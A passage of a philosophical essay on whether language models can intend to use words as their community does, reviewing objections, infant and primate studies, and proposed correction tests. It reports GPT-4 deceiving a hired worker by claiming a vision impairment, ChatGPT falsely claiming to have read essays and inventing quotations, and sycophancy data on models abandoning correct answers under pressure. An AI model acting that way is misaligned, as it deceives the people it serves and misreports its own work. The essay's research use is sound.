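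Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that vectors have endless possible interpretations, so two vectors for "bat" would not show that one stands for the animal. But the same argument applies equally to patterns of activity in Sita's brain. If history determines what those patterns stand for, a critic has to explain why it could not also determine what a network's vectors stand for.

A more serious gap is that these experiments examine a word already in the text, whereas an intention must operate before the word appears. The model's output vocabulary has a single entry for "bat", just as Sita makes the same sound for both meanings, so the relevant evidence would be about the state that led the model to choose the word. Experiments on planning ahead are relevant to this question.

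### Training that rewards only prediction

Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, near the university, and says so because she wants to give a sincere answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model does nothing like this, because its training rewards only the prediction of tokens. On their view, any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next token. They add that networks of the same design can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so a network has no way of knowing whether its vectors stand for words or for the brain activity of a fish.

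The argument that a language model cannot have intentions because it only predicts tokens is a common form of what Millière and Buckner call the *Redescription Fallacy*. Describing a piano as hammers striking strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony. Likewise, a model does predict tokens, but a critic needs evidence that a system doing so cannot also have beliefs or intentions. A system also need not aim at the standard by which it was selected. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, but people intend many other things.

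Training a network to predict may even lead it to represent things that its data don't contain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of AlphaFold, a network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often gets the position of one exactly right, with the surrounding parts of the protein correctly arranged. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes a suggestion by Levinstein and Herrmann that having beliefs might similarly help a model to predict tokens.

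These replies show that the training method alone does not rule out intentions, but not that any model has one.

Stone and Stojnić give a stronger version of the objection, based on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently give higher scores to texts that express any particular claim. Suppose it gives higher scores to texts containing the word "yes". If a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P, the chatbot may answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. Stone and Stojnić also doubt that such a chatbot has the kind of commitment Bratman describes, because this training makes it choose whatever output is likely to score well.

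This objection concerns communicative intentions. A deferential intention does not require wanting to express a particular claim, and training on prediction does at least push a network towards other people's usage. But the point about commitment applies to both kinds of intention. If a model follows botanists' use of "beech" only as long as no other answer would please the user more, it has not committed itself to their usage. A tester can check this by setting up a conversation in which the user would dislike an answer that follows the botanists' usage, and seeing whether the model still follows it.

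### Random choices and unstable answers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining objection is that models choose their words partly at random. An engineer can adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature, T, which divides each token's score before the softmax formula turns it into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Token scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04 at 0.7, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as a typical good setting. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1. Sita may also choose among several wordings, but each would express what she believes, whereas a model's candidate tokens need not have anything like this in common. Each token affects what comes next, so the same question can lead to contradictory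 answers on different occasions.

But the randomness comes from the temperature, a setting that an engineer can change without changing the network's parameters. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. It would be strange if lowering the temperature could give a network an intention it had lacked. Randomness also matters only when the model assigns substantial probability to conflicting answers. If nearly all the probable continuations use "beech" for beeches, random sampling will change the wording but seldom the usage.

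Human speech has some randomness too. Stone and Stojnić describe how activation in a speaker's mental vocabulary spreads from the intended word to related ones, so people sometimes say "tennis bat" when they want "tennis racket". Nobody concludes that these speakers intended nothing. We call it a slip because the speaker was aiming at another word and will usually correct herself. A model's unlikely token could be a slip in the same sense if the model then returned to its earlier usage, but not if it carried on from the token the software had drawn.

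Millière and Buckner base their objection on the general instability of language models. Communicative intentions, they say, are fairly determinate, last for some time and fit rationally with the speaker's other aims and beliefs. They often form a hierarchy, as when a philosophy professor intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of her intention to teach her students something. A model is far less consistent. Asked to answer as a bird scientist, it will tend to state facts about birds, but asked to answer as a conspiracy theorist, it may say that birds are really robots.

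Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model's paragraph about a retiring chief executive that ends "She left the company in a strong position." The strong position could be hers or the company's. If the context does not settle which, they doubt that there is any fact about what the model meant.

Instability of this kind is good evidence against some communicative intentions, but weaker evidence against deferential ones. The scientist and the conspiracy theorist both use "bird" for birds. If the conspiracy theorist used it for something else, his claim that birds are robots would not contradict anything the scientist says. To apply the objection to deferential intentions, a critic would have to show that a model's usage is unstable, not just its opinions. The objection's success may also depend on whether the intention is attributed to the network, the conversation or the character.

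Millière and Buckner also qualify their own objection with an example from a safety test that OpenAI reported. GPT-4 needed a worker hired online to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model seemed to follow a smaller aim of its own within the task people had given it, but they point out that this is only an anecdote about a system outsiders could not examine.

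This part of the objection was about an earlier generation of models, which its proponents thought incapable of long-term planning. *Can AI systems have free will?* reports that AI systems have become dramatically more capable agents in recent years, so this part needs new evidence. Such evidence can be gathered because the objection is about how models behave.

### The octopus that has never seen a coconut

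Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. In their best-known example, as Piantadosi and Hill retell it, an octopus learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. It can talk about coconuts as they do, but this skill does not help it decide which object is a coconut. Knowing which words often occur near "coconut" does not help either, because the octopus does not know what those words refer to. Bender and Koller understand meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. Applied to models, the argument is that a system with no contact with bats cannot intend to refer to them.

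Piantadosi and Hill reply that a word's meaning does not come mainly from what it refers to. A postage stamp might be made of glass, too small to see, or a radio tag inside the envelope. Nobody has considered every possible kind of stamp, so they think the concept must come mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. They argue that the octopus and language models both know some of these relations. They conclude that a model has a kind of "semantic intent", because its words come from internal states related to one another in such ways.

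This is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intention, but they dispute that a model's internal states have the right content. They object that the same pattern of relations can fit several subjects. For example, the logical rules for "and" also describe an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on.

A deferential intention avoids much of this dispute, because Putnam's speaker can have one about "elm" without being able to recognise an elm. The octopus could similarly intend to use "coconut" for whatever the two people use it for, without being able to recognise a coconut. It would have to represent the two people as speakers whose usage it should follow, but the example gives no reason to think that it could not. The example is more effective against an intention directed at a particular thing.

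Whether a model has contact with the world is an empirical question, and the answer also varies from system to system. Some models can process images as well as text. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that human feedback in later training can connect even a text-only model's outputs to the world, because it introduces a standard from outside the text. The objection also depends on what referential intentions are, and the elm example suggests that at least some do not require contact with the world.

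### The Chinese room and consciousness

John Searle's argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) applies to every computer program. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass Chinese characters into the room, and he works out which characters to pass back by following rules that identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming characters include questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer running one only manipulates symbols, as he does in the room.

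A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand it. Critics say this assumes what he needs to prove, because the system could understand Chinese even if the man running it does not.

The man in Searle's story does not know that the symbols are questions and answers, so he can hardly intend to use them as Chinese speakers do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly claim that a network cannot distinguish language from brain scans. But if somebody told the man what the symbols were, he could have a deferential intention without understanding any Chinese. He could intend his characters to mean whatever Chinese speakers mean by them, much as the captured American soldier intended his line of verse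 to count as German.

So deference is possible without understanding the words. But this does not answer Searle, because the man in the room already has a mind and can form intentions about symbols he does not understand. Searle denied that a program could produce such a mind, and thought that a mind depended on causal powers of the brain. He thought machines had purposes only metaphorically, as an extension of their users' purposes. On his view, no answer from a chatbot would be evidence that running its program had given it an intention. His argument is about what an intention is, so tests of word use cannot refute it.

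Few people would claim that an intention to follow other people's usage must be conscious every time someone speaks. Stone and Stojnić describe word production as largely unconscious and automatic. An objector could instead require only that the intention be capable of becoming conscious, as Searle later did for mental states generally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the implicit intentions they propose are not wholly inaccessible to consciousness in the way digestion is. But they admit that it is hard to distinguish an attitude that someone is aware of but cannot put into words from one that is truly inaccessible.

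Another objection is that only a conscious being can have an intention, even an unconscious one. This is natural if intending requires that success or failure matter to someone. But Bratman's account describes what intentions do, such as settling questions and excluding conflicting options, and none of these roles obviously requires experience. A critic who adds consciousness to the definition should explain how it helps keep one's use of "elm" in line with other people's. If consciousness is required, a tester would also have to find out whether the model is conscious, and researchers have no agreed way to do that.

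### Intentions as the best explanation

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that there is reason to attribute intentions to models because doing so may best explain their behaviour. Dennett's example was a chess computer, whose opponent does better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its circuits. *Can AI systems have free will?* takes a similar view of many AI systems, arguing that descriptions of low-level algorithms alone would miss what these systems can do. It defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a goal or a ranking of possible outcomes. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also taken an interpretationist approach to the question of what ChatGPT wants.

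Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for evidence in a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, including theories based on information, causes and structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow language agents, which combine a language model with a memory of written sentences, to have beliefs and desires. One requirement, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that such states can be true or false and can cause behaviour. The sentences in an agent's memory seem to meet it, because they can be true or false and they influence what the agent does.

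This last step will not persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that a machine's sentences are meaningless unless the machine has suitable intentions, so its stored sentences cannot be used to show that it has them. *AI Wellbeing* also acknowledges that psychofunctionalists may disagree, because they hold that mental states must play the roles that psychology finds in people. A machine's internal organisation may be too different for its states to play those roles.

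*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, goes further. Stone and Stojnić quote its thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which makes assertions, asks questions and has beliefs and desires. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever rely on what people naturally say about chatbots. Observers attribute a set of connected abilities to ChatGPT, and Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should be very cautious about dismissing these judgements. They also think existing theories of mind and language may be too focused on human beings if they cannot accommodate the judgements. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

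People's impressions of a chatbot can also be badly wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It wrote that it would read them as an editor would, and called one "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it had read every word, and quoted lines that she had not written. It later wrote that it had been unable to retrieve one of the essays. Anyone who believed its earlier replies would have concluded that it had read the essays and formed opinions about them.

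An interpretationist need not accept such first impressions, because the false quotations are also behaviour that needs explaining. But a system might behave perfectly and still seem to lack a mind. Millière and Buckner discuss Ned Block's imaginary machine, known as Blockhead, which looks up every reply in an enormous table that programmers prepared in advance. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's. We could predict its replies very well by attributing intentions to it, yet most philosophers think it is not intelligent.

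Nobody could build Blockhead, which looks up each reply in a table. If a user could say any of 100 things at each turn, a table for conversations of 50 turns would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So good conversation is strong evidence that a real system is doing something other than looking up whole replies. But the example shows that how a system produces its answers can matter, and language models memorise some of their training text. Millière and Buckner argue that models also combine patterns in new ways, and they treat the comparison with Blockhead as a hypothesis to test. An interpretationist who takes internal processes into account can also treat a model's deference to its linguistic community as a hypothesis to test.

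The objection that interpretationism attributes intentions too easily is strongest if an intention can be attributed whenever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. The standard is much higher if the intention must also explain the behaviour better than simpler alternatives do. Suppose a model calls an elm a beech, then accepts a botanist's correction. It might intend to follow botanists' usage, but sycophancy would explain its acceptance equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, a user could then wrongly insist that the tree is a beech. We would expect a sycophantic model to agree, and a model that intends to follow botanists' usage to keep calling the tree an elm.

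## How such intentions are recognised in children and animals

Infants and chimpanzees cannot explain what they intend by a word, but psychologists and biologists have ways of collecting evidence about their intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding language models to a higher standard than ordinary speakers such as children, so a tester needs to know from this research what children do with words.

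A speaker might need to be ready to draw the inferences that other speakers draw. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still infer from "This is an elm" that the thing is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen consider this requirement and doubt that it would be hard for language models to meet, since they are good at learning connections between words. For the same reason, meeting it would be poor evidence of an intention. Experiments have also examined whether infants expect other people to use a word as the first speaker did, which is closer to deference.

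### Whether infants treat words as shared

A nine-month-old says few words or none, so experimenters rely on how long she looks at things. In a habituation experiment, they repeat an event until she loses interest, then change one feature. If she looks longer at the changed event, they conclude that she expected something else.

Henderson and Scott (2015), in *She called that thing a mido*, describe an experiment by Buresh and Woodward with 12-month-olds. The infants watched a person hold one of two unfamiliar objects and say either "medo" or "Ooh. Mmmmm." Then the same person or a new one made the same sound while holding one of the objects. If the sound was "medo", the infants looked longer when the speaker held a different object from before, even if the speaker was new. They did not do this when the sound only expressed pleasure. They seem to have expected a new person to use the word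 for the same object, but not to like the same object.

Henderson and Woodward found the same contrast in younger infants, in *Nine-month-old infants generalize object labels, but not object preferences across individuals* (2012). In one experiment, they taught infants a new word for an object and tested whether the infants expected a second speaker to use it consistently. In the other, they compared words with preferences. The infants expected words, but not preferences, to carry over from one person to another. Henderson and Graham (2005), in *Two-Year-Olds' Appreciation of the Shared Nature of Novel Object Labels*, found a similar result in 128 children aged 24 to 27 months, who learned either an object's name or that the experimenter liked it while playing a finding game.

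The comparison with preferences matters because an infant might simply expect everyone to do the same thing with the same object. Infants do notice preferences. In Liu and Sun's *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (2018), 13-month-olds in China looked longer when a person who had preferred one kind of object switched to another kind, even after the objects had changed colour. But the infants did not expect a second person to share the preference.

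People share words only with others who speak the same language, and Henderson and Scott tested whether infants expect this. They recruited thirty 13-month-olds in New Zealand who heard English between 40 and 65 per cent of the time. A man and a woman sang nursery rhymes on video. For 14 infants both sang in English, while for the other 16 the man sang in French. The man then picked up one of two objects and said "medo", and the infants watched until they lost interest. Finally the woman said "medo" while picking up either the same object or the other one.

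When the man had sung in French, 13 of the 16 infants looked longer if the woman used his word for the same object, as though surprised that she knew it. Only 9 of 22 infants who heard mostly English did so. When both adults had sung in English, 11 of the 14 bilingual infants looked longer if the woman used the word for the other object, but the difference in average looking time was not statistically significant. Henderson and Scott suggest that bilingual infants may assume that other people know several languages too. The groups were small, and the infants who had heard French also looked longer at the man's final "medo", before the woman spoke. Henderson and Scott could not fully explain this, but the difference between the two groups remained after they adjusted for it in their main analysis.

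So by about their first birthday, infants have expectations about who shares a word with whom. But these experiments measure what infants expect of other people, and expecting others to agree about "medo" is different from holding one's own use to the standard. A linguist who studied a dialect without speaking it would be surprised by the same events.

*Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* describes an experiment by Koenig and Echols that comes closer to showing that infants recognise a standard. 16-month-olds saw photographs of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe, and heard each one named in a sentence such as "That's a shoe". Some infants heard only correct names and others only false ones. The voice came either from a person in the room or from an audio speaker. Infants looked longer at a person who gave false names than at one who gave correct names, but false names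 did not make them look longer at the audio speaker. Apparently they expected people, but not audio speakers, to get names right.

Infants could look longer at a person who calls a cat a shoe only because it is a strange sight. The evidence from older children is clearer. In 1982 the psychologist Roy Pea reported that two-year-olds say "no" to someone who misnames a familiar object. There is also evidence that infants track how someone else understands a word. *Fourteen-month-old infants track the language comprehension of communicative partners* measured infants' N400, a brain response that typically grows when a word does not fit its context. In the second experiment, the word fitted the object the infant could see, but on half the trials an adult beside the infant falsely believed that a different object was there. The study concludes from the infants' N400 responses that they were following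 the adult's understanding of the word.

None of this proves that a child intends her own words to conform to her community's usage. The evidence for that comes from everyday behaviour. Children use the words they hear for the same things as the people around them, and do so while trying to get juice or attention. The experimental results come from children who already have many aims.

### Whether children know who the experts are

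A general expectation that people agree is not enough for Putnam's elm example, because some people know more about elms than others. Noles cites Lutz and Keil (2002) as finding that children as young as three understand that people have different areas of expertise. Lutz and Keil tested 104 children aged three to five in two studies. Children of all three ages could tell which of two familiar experts, a doctor or a car mechanic, would know an observable fact. Four- and five-year-olds could also tell which would understand an underlying scientific principle. All three age groups had difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of expert.

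In seven later studies, Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008) found that even five-year-olds could group pieces of knowledge roughly as university science departments do, without knowing that such departments exist. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) cite this as evidence that children recognise that other people's knowledge is organised in this way.

These children know whom to ask, which Cappelen and Deutsch call epistemic deference. A girl who would ask a gardener whether a tree is an elm has not yet shown that the gardener's use determines what *her* word "elm" stands for. Three-year-olds, who struggle with scientific principles even when the expert is a doctor, already use many words successfully. If they can refer to things with those words, reference does not require an understanding of expertise, and a tester should not require it of a model.

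As a control, Lutz and Keil also used a computer to check whether the older children could have succeeded just by knowing which words tend to occur together, such as "doctor" and "medicine". The analysis indicated that they could not. But language models learn much richer patterns than these, so a similar analysis would not show that a model's success depended on anything besides text.

Judging by children, the standard for having such an intention is fairly low. A speaker should expect other members of her community to use a word as she does, should not expect this of outsiders, and should treat a wrong name as a mistake. She does not need a theory of reference or a list of experts. However, the case of children does not show whether these abilities alone are enough to infer the intention, because people who make the inference about a child already know that the speaker is a child.

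### Signals aimed at an audience

Researchers can take less for granted with animals than with children. In *Exorcising Grice's ghost* (2017), Townsend, Koski and colleagues set out to make tests of intentional communication comparable across species. On Grice's account, a speaker wants her audience to recognise her intention and to respond partly because they recognise it. Dennett turned accounts of this kind into a series of levels of intentionality. At zero order, an animal signals without intending anything; at first order, it intends to produce a response; and at higher orders, it represents what other animals think or intend.

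Townsend and colleagues object to making higher orders of intentionality a condition of intentional communication, because young children find it hard to represent what one person thinks about another's thoughts, and even adults do not always do so in conversation. They also point out that researchers who studied apes' gestures asked whether the gestures served a goal, while those who studied calls asked whether the caller was trying to change what others believed. Given these different standards, it is unsurprising that gestures looked more intentional than calls. Mandelkern and Linzen warn of the same kind of double standard in comparisons of models and children.

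Townsend and colleagues propose that an animal communicates intentionally if it meets three conditions. First, it acts with a goal. Second, it directs voluntary signals at a recipient as a means to that goal. Third, the signals change the recipient's behaviour in a way that helps achieve the goal, reliably enough to exclude coincidence.

Researchers look for several signs that the conditions hold. An animal that directs a signal at an audience may produce it only when certain others are present, or only when they can see it. An animal with a goal will persist or try another signal if the first fails, and will stop when it succeeds. Townsend and colleagues recommend testing this "stopping rule" by experiment, for instance by arranging for the goal to come about early or late. *Inferential Communication* lists attention to the recipient, gaze alternation, persistence and elaboration as the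 core signs, and traces them to research on human infants.

Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, applied these ideas to wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. They placed a moving model of a python where the chimpanzees would find it and recorded their calls. Two of the chimpanzees' three types of alarm call showed the signs of intention. The chimpanzees called more when friends arrived, but not when others did. They watched their audience while calling and looked back and forth. They also tended to keep calling until the others were safe, even when they were already safe themselves, as one would expect if they aimed to warn them.

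Townsend and colleagues do not claim that this proves intentional communication. The study did not measure whether the calls changed what other chimpanzees did, so it does not show whether their condition about recipients is met. Other observations suggest that chimpanzees respond to such calls by scanning their surroundings and climbing trees. Townsend and colleagues also accept that each sign of intention has a simpler explanation on its own. An ape could have learned a habit of gesturing only when it can see a face, and persistence could come from an emotion that lasts until the animal gets what it wants. They therefore look for several signs of intention in the same signal, because one simple explanation is less likely to cover them all.

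Some researchers think this is too weak a standard. Cognition and Culture's *Exit Ghost?* compares signals with lures. An animal that follows a lure does what the trapper wants, but it would fare better if it ignored lures, whereas human brains have arguably evolved to be receptive to words. A description that mentions only goals and changed behaviour leaves out this difference, which Grice's theory tries to explain. *Meaning in great ape communication* argues that it is still a matter of judgement whether apes, or infants who cannot yet talk, communicate in Grice's sense. It calls for experiments that can distinguish signalling openly, so that the audience can recognise the intention, from merely acting on an intention.

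The disagreement is about communicative intentions. Even if the chimpanzees intend to warn their friends, it doesn't follow that they are trying to use a call as their community uses it. Signs of persistence and stopping could show that a model aims to be understood by an audience. The experiments on shared words are a better guide to whether it defers to its community's usage.

### Block's table of answers

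"Psychologism and Behaviorism" (Block, 1981) describes Blockhead, a machine that takes its replies from a stored table. Blockhead could show all of these signs that are possible in writing. Its table holds whole conversations of up to an hour, including those where it rewords a reply that the judge misunderstood and those where it changes the subject once she understands.

The machine would also pass a test with made-up words. Its table covers everything a judge can type, including conversations in which she introduces "medo" or any other string of letters. Block thought that the machine would display only its programmers' intelligence. Likewise, any intention to conform to other people's usage would belong to the programmers.

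The table would be too large to exist, so the example has limited force against real machines, and a tester can choose questions whose answers a real machine is unlikely to have stored. Suppose she draws at random from 1,000 invented words, 1,000 objects and 100 imaginary clubs, and tells the model that the members of one club use one of the words for one of the objects. There are 100 million possible introductions of this kind, so a conversation that starts with three of them has about 10²⁴ possible openings. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which could contain almost none of these openings. If the model handles a random sample of these conversations correctly, stored answers are not a credible explanation.

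Ruling out a table of stored conversations leaves explanations other than an intention. For example, a network could learn a general habit of repeating whatever word the latest speaker used, and this habit would work for every invented word.

### What typed exchanges leave out

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson argued that this format hides the links between words and the world. People come to mean dogs by "dog" partly through dealing with dogs and with other speakers who are responding to the same dogs. The judge can see that the machine's replies make sense as English, but can't see whether anything like this lies behind them. Davidson did not object to judging a machine from outside, but he thought Turing's test let the judge observe too little.

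Primate researchers face a similar gap. If a monkey looks back and forth between a recipient and an object while gesturing, it may be communicating about the object. *Intentional gestural communication amongst red-capped mangabeys* reports only one possible instance, when a monkey was begging for food, and the video didn't show the monkey's gaze clearly enough for the instance to be counted. Adult primates rarely communicate about objects in natural settings, so researchers often prompt them to do so by putting food out of an ape's reach near a person who could fetch it. A tester could similarly show an image-processing model two trees and ask it to tell a user which one to prune.

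The case of Izzy suggests that Davidson's objection has limits, since a judge reading Izzy's messages about Peano would see no more than Turing's judge does. But someone who saw only the screen would not know that Izzy is human. The story therefore supports the claim that text can be enough for reference, but it doesn't show that text is enough evidence that reference has occurred.

A better reply is that the tester doesn't have to rely on the conversation alone. She may know that the network learned from texts by people who had dealt with dogs. Davidson would probably answer that this is the writers' contact with the world, not the machine's. But a deferential intention depends mainly on links to other speakers, and many of those can appear in writing. When a user mentions Mrs Lindqvist, the record contains the model's whole history with the name. The tester still cannot tell from the record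 whether Mrs Lindqvist exists, but she can see whether the model takes the name from the user and how it uses the name afterwards.

Davidson's objection is therefore more serious for a test of whether the model can refer to beeches than for a test of whether it follows botanists' use of "beech". It also explains why signs such as rewording are weak evidence when a tester knows nothing about how the system came to show them. These signs are even weaker evidence given what testers know about language models.

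### Signs learned from human text

People who write to each other address an audience, repeat what their readers have missed, try other words and stop when they succeed. A network trained to predict such text will tend to reproduce this behaviour, whether or not it intends anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raise the same difficulty about signs of feeling in chatbots and call it the gaming problem.

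| Sign | What a chatbot might do | How text alone could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a signal at an audience | Choose simpler words for a child than for a botanist | Books for children and for botanists use different words |
| Checking attention | Ask whether the user is following | Tutors in written dialogues ask this |
| Persisting after failure | Return to a point the user missed | People repeat unanswered questions |
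| Changing the means | Give an example when a definition fails | Many explanations restate a point in this way |
| Stopping on success | Change the subject once the user has understood | Conversations move on after "I see" |
| Treating a word as shared | Expect a second user to mean the same by a new name | Speakers in a story usually share their names for things |

A standard rule of probability shows how much this matters. If I is the hypothesis that the system has the intention, and S is a sign, then

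P(I | S) / P(not I | S) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(S | I) / P(S | not I)].

The left side gives the odds of an intention after the tester observes the sign. They equal the earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely the sign is with the intention than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ape would change a failed gesture 90 per cent of the time if it had a goal and 10 per cent of the time if it had none. Seeing the change multiplies the odds by nine. But suppose a model would reword a failed explanation 85 per cent of the time from learning on text alone, and 90 per cent of the time if it also had an intention. Seeing the rewording then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

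Townsend and colleagues recommend collecting more signs when studying animals, but this helps much less with a machine. An ape's persistence and its gesturing to a face have different simple explanations. If three such explanations each had a one-in-five chance of being right, independently of one another, all three would be right only once in 125 times. In a machine, learning from human text explains every sign in the table, so observing another one hardly makes that explanation less likely.

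The complexity needed as evidence also differs between animals and models. Townsend and colleagues quote James Hurford's suggestion of inferring voluntary calling only when the circumstances of a call are too complex for genes to have fixed the response. The equivalent for a model would be a pattern of word use too complex to learn from text, and these networks are best at predicting complex patterns in text.

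A defender of models can reply that children, like Sellars's beginner, also learn from other people's speech, and nobody thinks this prevents them from having intentions later. This is a good reply to the claim that a learned sign is never a sign of intention. The signs could even appear because training has produced the intention, which might help a network predict human text. But a tester still needs evidence that distinguishes a network with the intention from one that only produces text like that of people who have it. Nobody has to take the second possibility seriously in a one-year-old, because she has not read trillions of words of other people's conversation.

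Some interpretationists would say that a system which behaved as though it had the intention in every possible situation would have it. Block's example is a reason to doubt this, although a network that generalised to endless new cases would be doing much more than reading from a table. In practice no model imitates people perfectly, so a tester can look for cases where imitation and intention would lead to different words.

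To find informative cases, the tester must say in advance what each explanation predicts. Townsend and colleagues similarly insist that researchers choose their criteria before they begin. If both explanations predict that the model will reword its answer, seeing it do so can't help the tester decide between them, however natural the rewording looks. A case is informative when people in the model's situation would usually write one word, but the intention in question requires another. Inventing a new word is not enough, because ordinary text contains many examples of people picking up new words from each other. The tester must also make the pattern of word use unfamiliar, for example by describing two clubs that share most of their words but use a few of them for different things, according to a rule that no real group follows.

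The tester also needs a comparison that separates a model's own use of a word from its knowledge of how other people use it. Suppose a model joins one of the clubs and uses "medo" for a gate, as the members do. The tester should also have it continue a conversation between two strangers, one from each club. If it predicts each speaker's usage correctly, it knows both usages, as a linguist might. Evidence of an intention would have to come from the model's own replies, when nobody has asked about the word and some other word would be easier or more welcome.

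Changing the training text would give stronger evidence but cost much more. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for machine consciousness, in which the system has had no access to what people say about consciousness. A developer could remove every passage where people correct one another's words, ask what a word means, or agree on a name, and then test whether the network still treated other people's use as a standard. Nobody could remove all the evidence that people conform to shared usage, because nearly every English sentence is an example of it. But if a network that had never read a correction accepted corrections only from speakers whose usage it had reason to follow, copying would not readily explain its behaviour.

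## Testing by correction and redefinition

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (excerpted in the MIT Open Learning Library) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. When he tells his doctor that he also has arthritis in his thigh, the doctor replies that he can't, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints. The patient's response to this correction makes the case a good starting point for a test.

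In the philosopher Michael McKinsey's retelling, the patient "stands corrected and defers to his doctor's linguistic authority". He could instead have answered that he uses "arthritis" for any pain of that kind, and that in his sense of the word he was right. He could only have been wrong about arthritis if his word already stood for arthritis, so his accepting the correction is evidence that he had been letting other people's use of the word determine what he was talking about.

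Burge compares a patient who mistakenly believes he has arthritis in his thigh with an imaginary patient who has the same personal history but lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wide range of ailments in joints, tendons, muscles and bones. The second patient makes no mistake in calling the ailment in his thigh "arthritis", and he seems to have no beliefs about arthritis, only about the wider condition. Nobody can make one person live the same life in two linguistic communities, but a tester can come close with a language model by copying a conversation and continuing each copy with texts from a different community.

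### Scoring the reply

A tester can turn the case into a procedure by getting a model to apply a word slightly too widely, telling the model how the community uses the word, and classifying its reply.

| Reply | What the patient might say | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits a mistake | "Then it can't be arthritis. I was wrong." | The community's use was his standard all along | Whether he stops using the word in the old way |
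| Says he used the word differently | "I meant any pain of that kind." | He had his own meaning, or is making an excuse | Whether his earlier uses fit the meaning he now claims |
| Insists | "It is arthritis, whatever you say." | He rejects the standard, or disputes what it is | What reasons he gives |

The third reply is the easiest to misread. A patient who insists he is right because his medical dictionary's definition includes thighs still defers to other people's usage, but thinks the doctor has it wrong. A tester should count that as a dispute about the community's usage, not a refusal to follow it. The second reply may be honest, since people can give words their own meanings. But if the patient refused last week to call a sore tendon "arthritis", he was not using the word then in the broad sense he now claims.

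A model may also decline to answer. In experiments on whether models follow the label definitions they are given, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that only GPT-4 detected inconsistencies in the definitions and declined to answer. This response shows that the model detected a conflict but not which usage it would follow, so it should be recorded as a separate outcome.

The tester should check whether a correction changes the model's other claims that use the word, not just whether the model apologises. On Kipper and Soysal's definition, the intention to use a word as the community does is a disposition to adjust one's confidence in whatever one expresses with the word. A patient who accepts the correction that arthritis affects only joints should therefore also doubt that his arthritis tablets will help his thigh. If a model apologises and then recommends the tablets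 for the thigh, it has changed little beyond what it says about the word.

### What makes models change their answers

A patient who agreed with whatever anyone told him would also accept correction. Language models have often behaved like that patient. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues that tested ten models on seven tasks. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked only "are you sure?", which gave them no new information.

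More recent studies test separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. When a model had answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it was given support for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The table gives averages over the four kinds of question.

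| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user made the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

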